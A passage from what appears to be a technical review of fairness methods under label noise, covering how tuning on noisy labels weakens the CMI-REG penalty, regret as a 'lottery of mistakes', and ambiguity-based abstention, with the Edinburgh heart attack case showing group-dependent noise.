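| Adult, both directions, CMI-REG | 0.836, 0.053 | 0.684, 0.091 | 0.706, 0.067 | 0.640, 0.095 |

On the income data without the penalty, tuning on noisy labels instead of clean ones widened the gap by almost half and lowered AUROC by 0.049. Tuning on noisy labels gave about the same results as using the default settings.

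Choosing settings with noisy labels also reduced the benefit of the CMI-REG penalty. On Adult with label errors in both directions, the penalty cut the gap by 47% when settings were chosen with clean labels and by 15% when they were chosen with noisy labels. On the income data, the benefit disappeared when noisy labels were used. These tests used the true noise matrices in training, so model selection alone accounts for the lost benefit.

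The formula produced small gaps on the income data, but it does not account for accuracy, and AUROC fell further than with noisy labels. A developer who used it would need to set a minimum accuracy and would have to measure accuracy on noisy labels.

Clean validation labels weren't always better than noisy ones. On Adult with errors in only one direction, the choice made no difference. With errors in both directions and no penalty, clean labels led to a lower AUROC. This may be because the Brier score rewards accurate probabilities more than good ranking, so it can favour a model that gives nearly everyone the same cautious score.

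### Mistakes that nobody can locate

Even when a method has a low true error and a small group gap, it may be impossible to tell which of its predictions are wrong. Nagaraj and colleagues describe the people affected as subject to a "lottery of mistakes", which they measure using regret. A prediction's regret is 1 if it appears right but is wrong, or appears wrong but is right, and 0 otherwise.

With ordinary training, a prediction appears right if it matches the recorded label. This appearance is misleading exactly when the label is wrong, whatever the model predicts. A person's expected regret is therefore the probability that their label is wrong, given the label and their features, and a better model doesn't reduce it. For loss correction, the definition compares the corrected loss with whether the prediction is actually wrong. Taken literally, this doesn't work, because the corrected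 loss for a single prediction isn't usually 0 or 1. The reported results are consistent with simply comparing predictions with recorded labels.

In the clinical experiments with 40% of positive labels flipped, regret was between 19.5% and 19.8% in every dataset, with or without loss correction. This is the share of wrong labels, since about half of the patients were truly positive. Many more patients had a label that might have been wrong, because any negative label could be a missed positive. These patients made up more than half of the total even when only 5% of positives were flipped, and about 70% at the highest noise rate.

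Loss correction did change the kind of mistake. On the lung cancer data, it reduced the share of apparently correct predictions that were wrong from 23.4% with ordinary training to 11.3%, but more of the correct predictions appeared wrong. (The paper defines the measure behind the two percentages as a share of all predictions, but its figures match a share of those that appear correct.)

Nagaraj and colleagues give no results by demographic group, but the link between regret and noise can be applied to the Edinburgh case. Under any training method, regret would equal the noise rate, which is about five times as high for women as for men. This difference would remain even with a perfect model, so regret measures how far the records mislead someone who checks the predictions against them, not how well the model treats each group.

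One method finds doubtful cases by drawing many plausible sets of corrected labels from an assumed noise model, training a new model on each set, and counting how often that model's prediction for a person disagrees with the label drawn for them. The share of disagreements is called ambiguity. In one of the shock datasets with 40% noise, dropping the most ambiguous 20% of training examples reduced error on clean test labels by 14.9%. With 20% noise, error among the remaining predictions was 6.6% lower when the most ambiguous 40% were withheld than when the least confident 40% were.

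The procedure requires the right noise model, which must include each group's own noise rates when noise depends on the group. It could also affect groups unequally. In Edinburgh, a woman recorded as not having had a heart attack had a 14% chance of having had one, compared with 3% for a man. If a hospital dropped the most ambiguous cases or withheld predictions for them, it would probably lose more of the women's data or give women fewer predictions.
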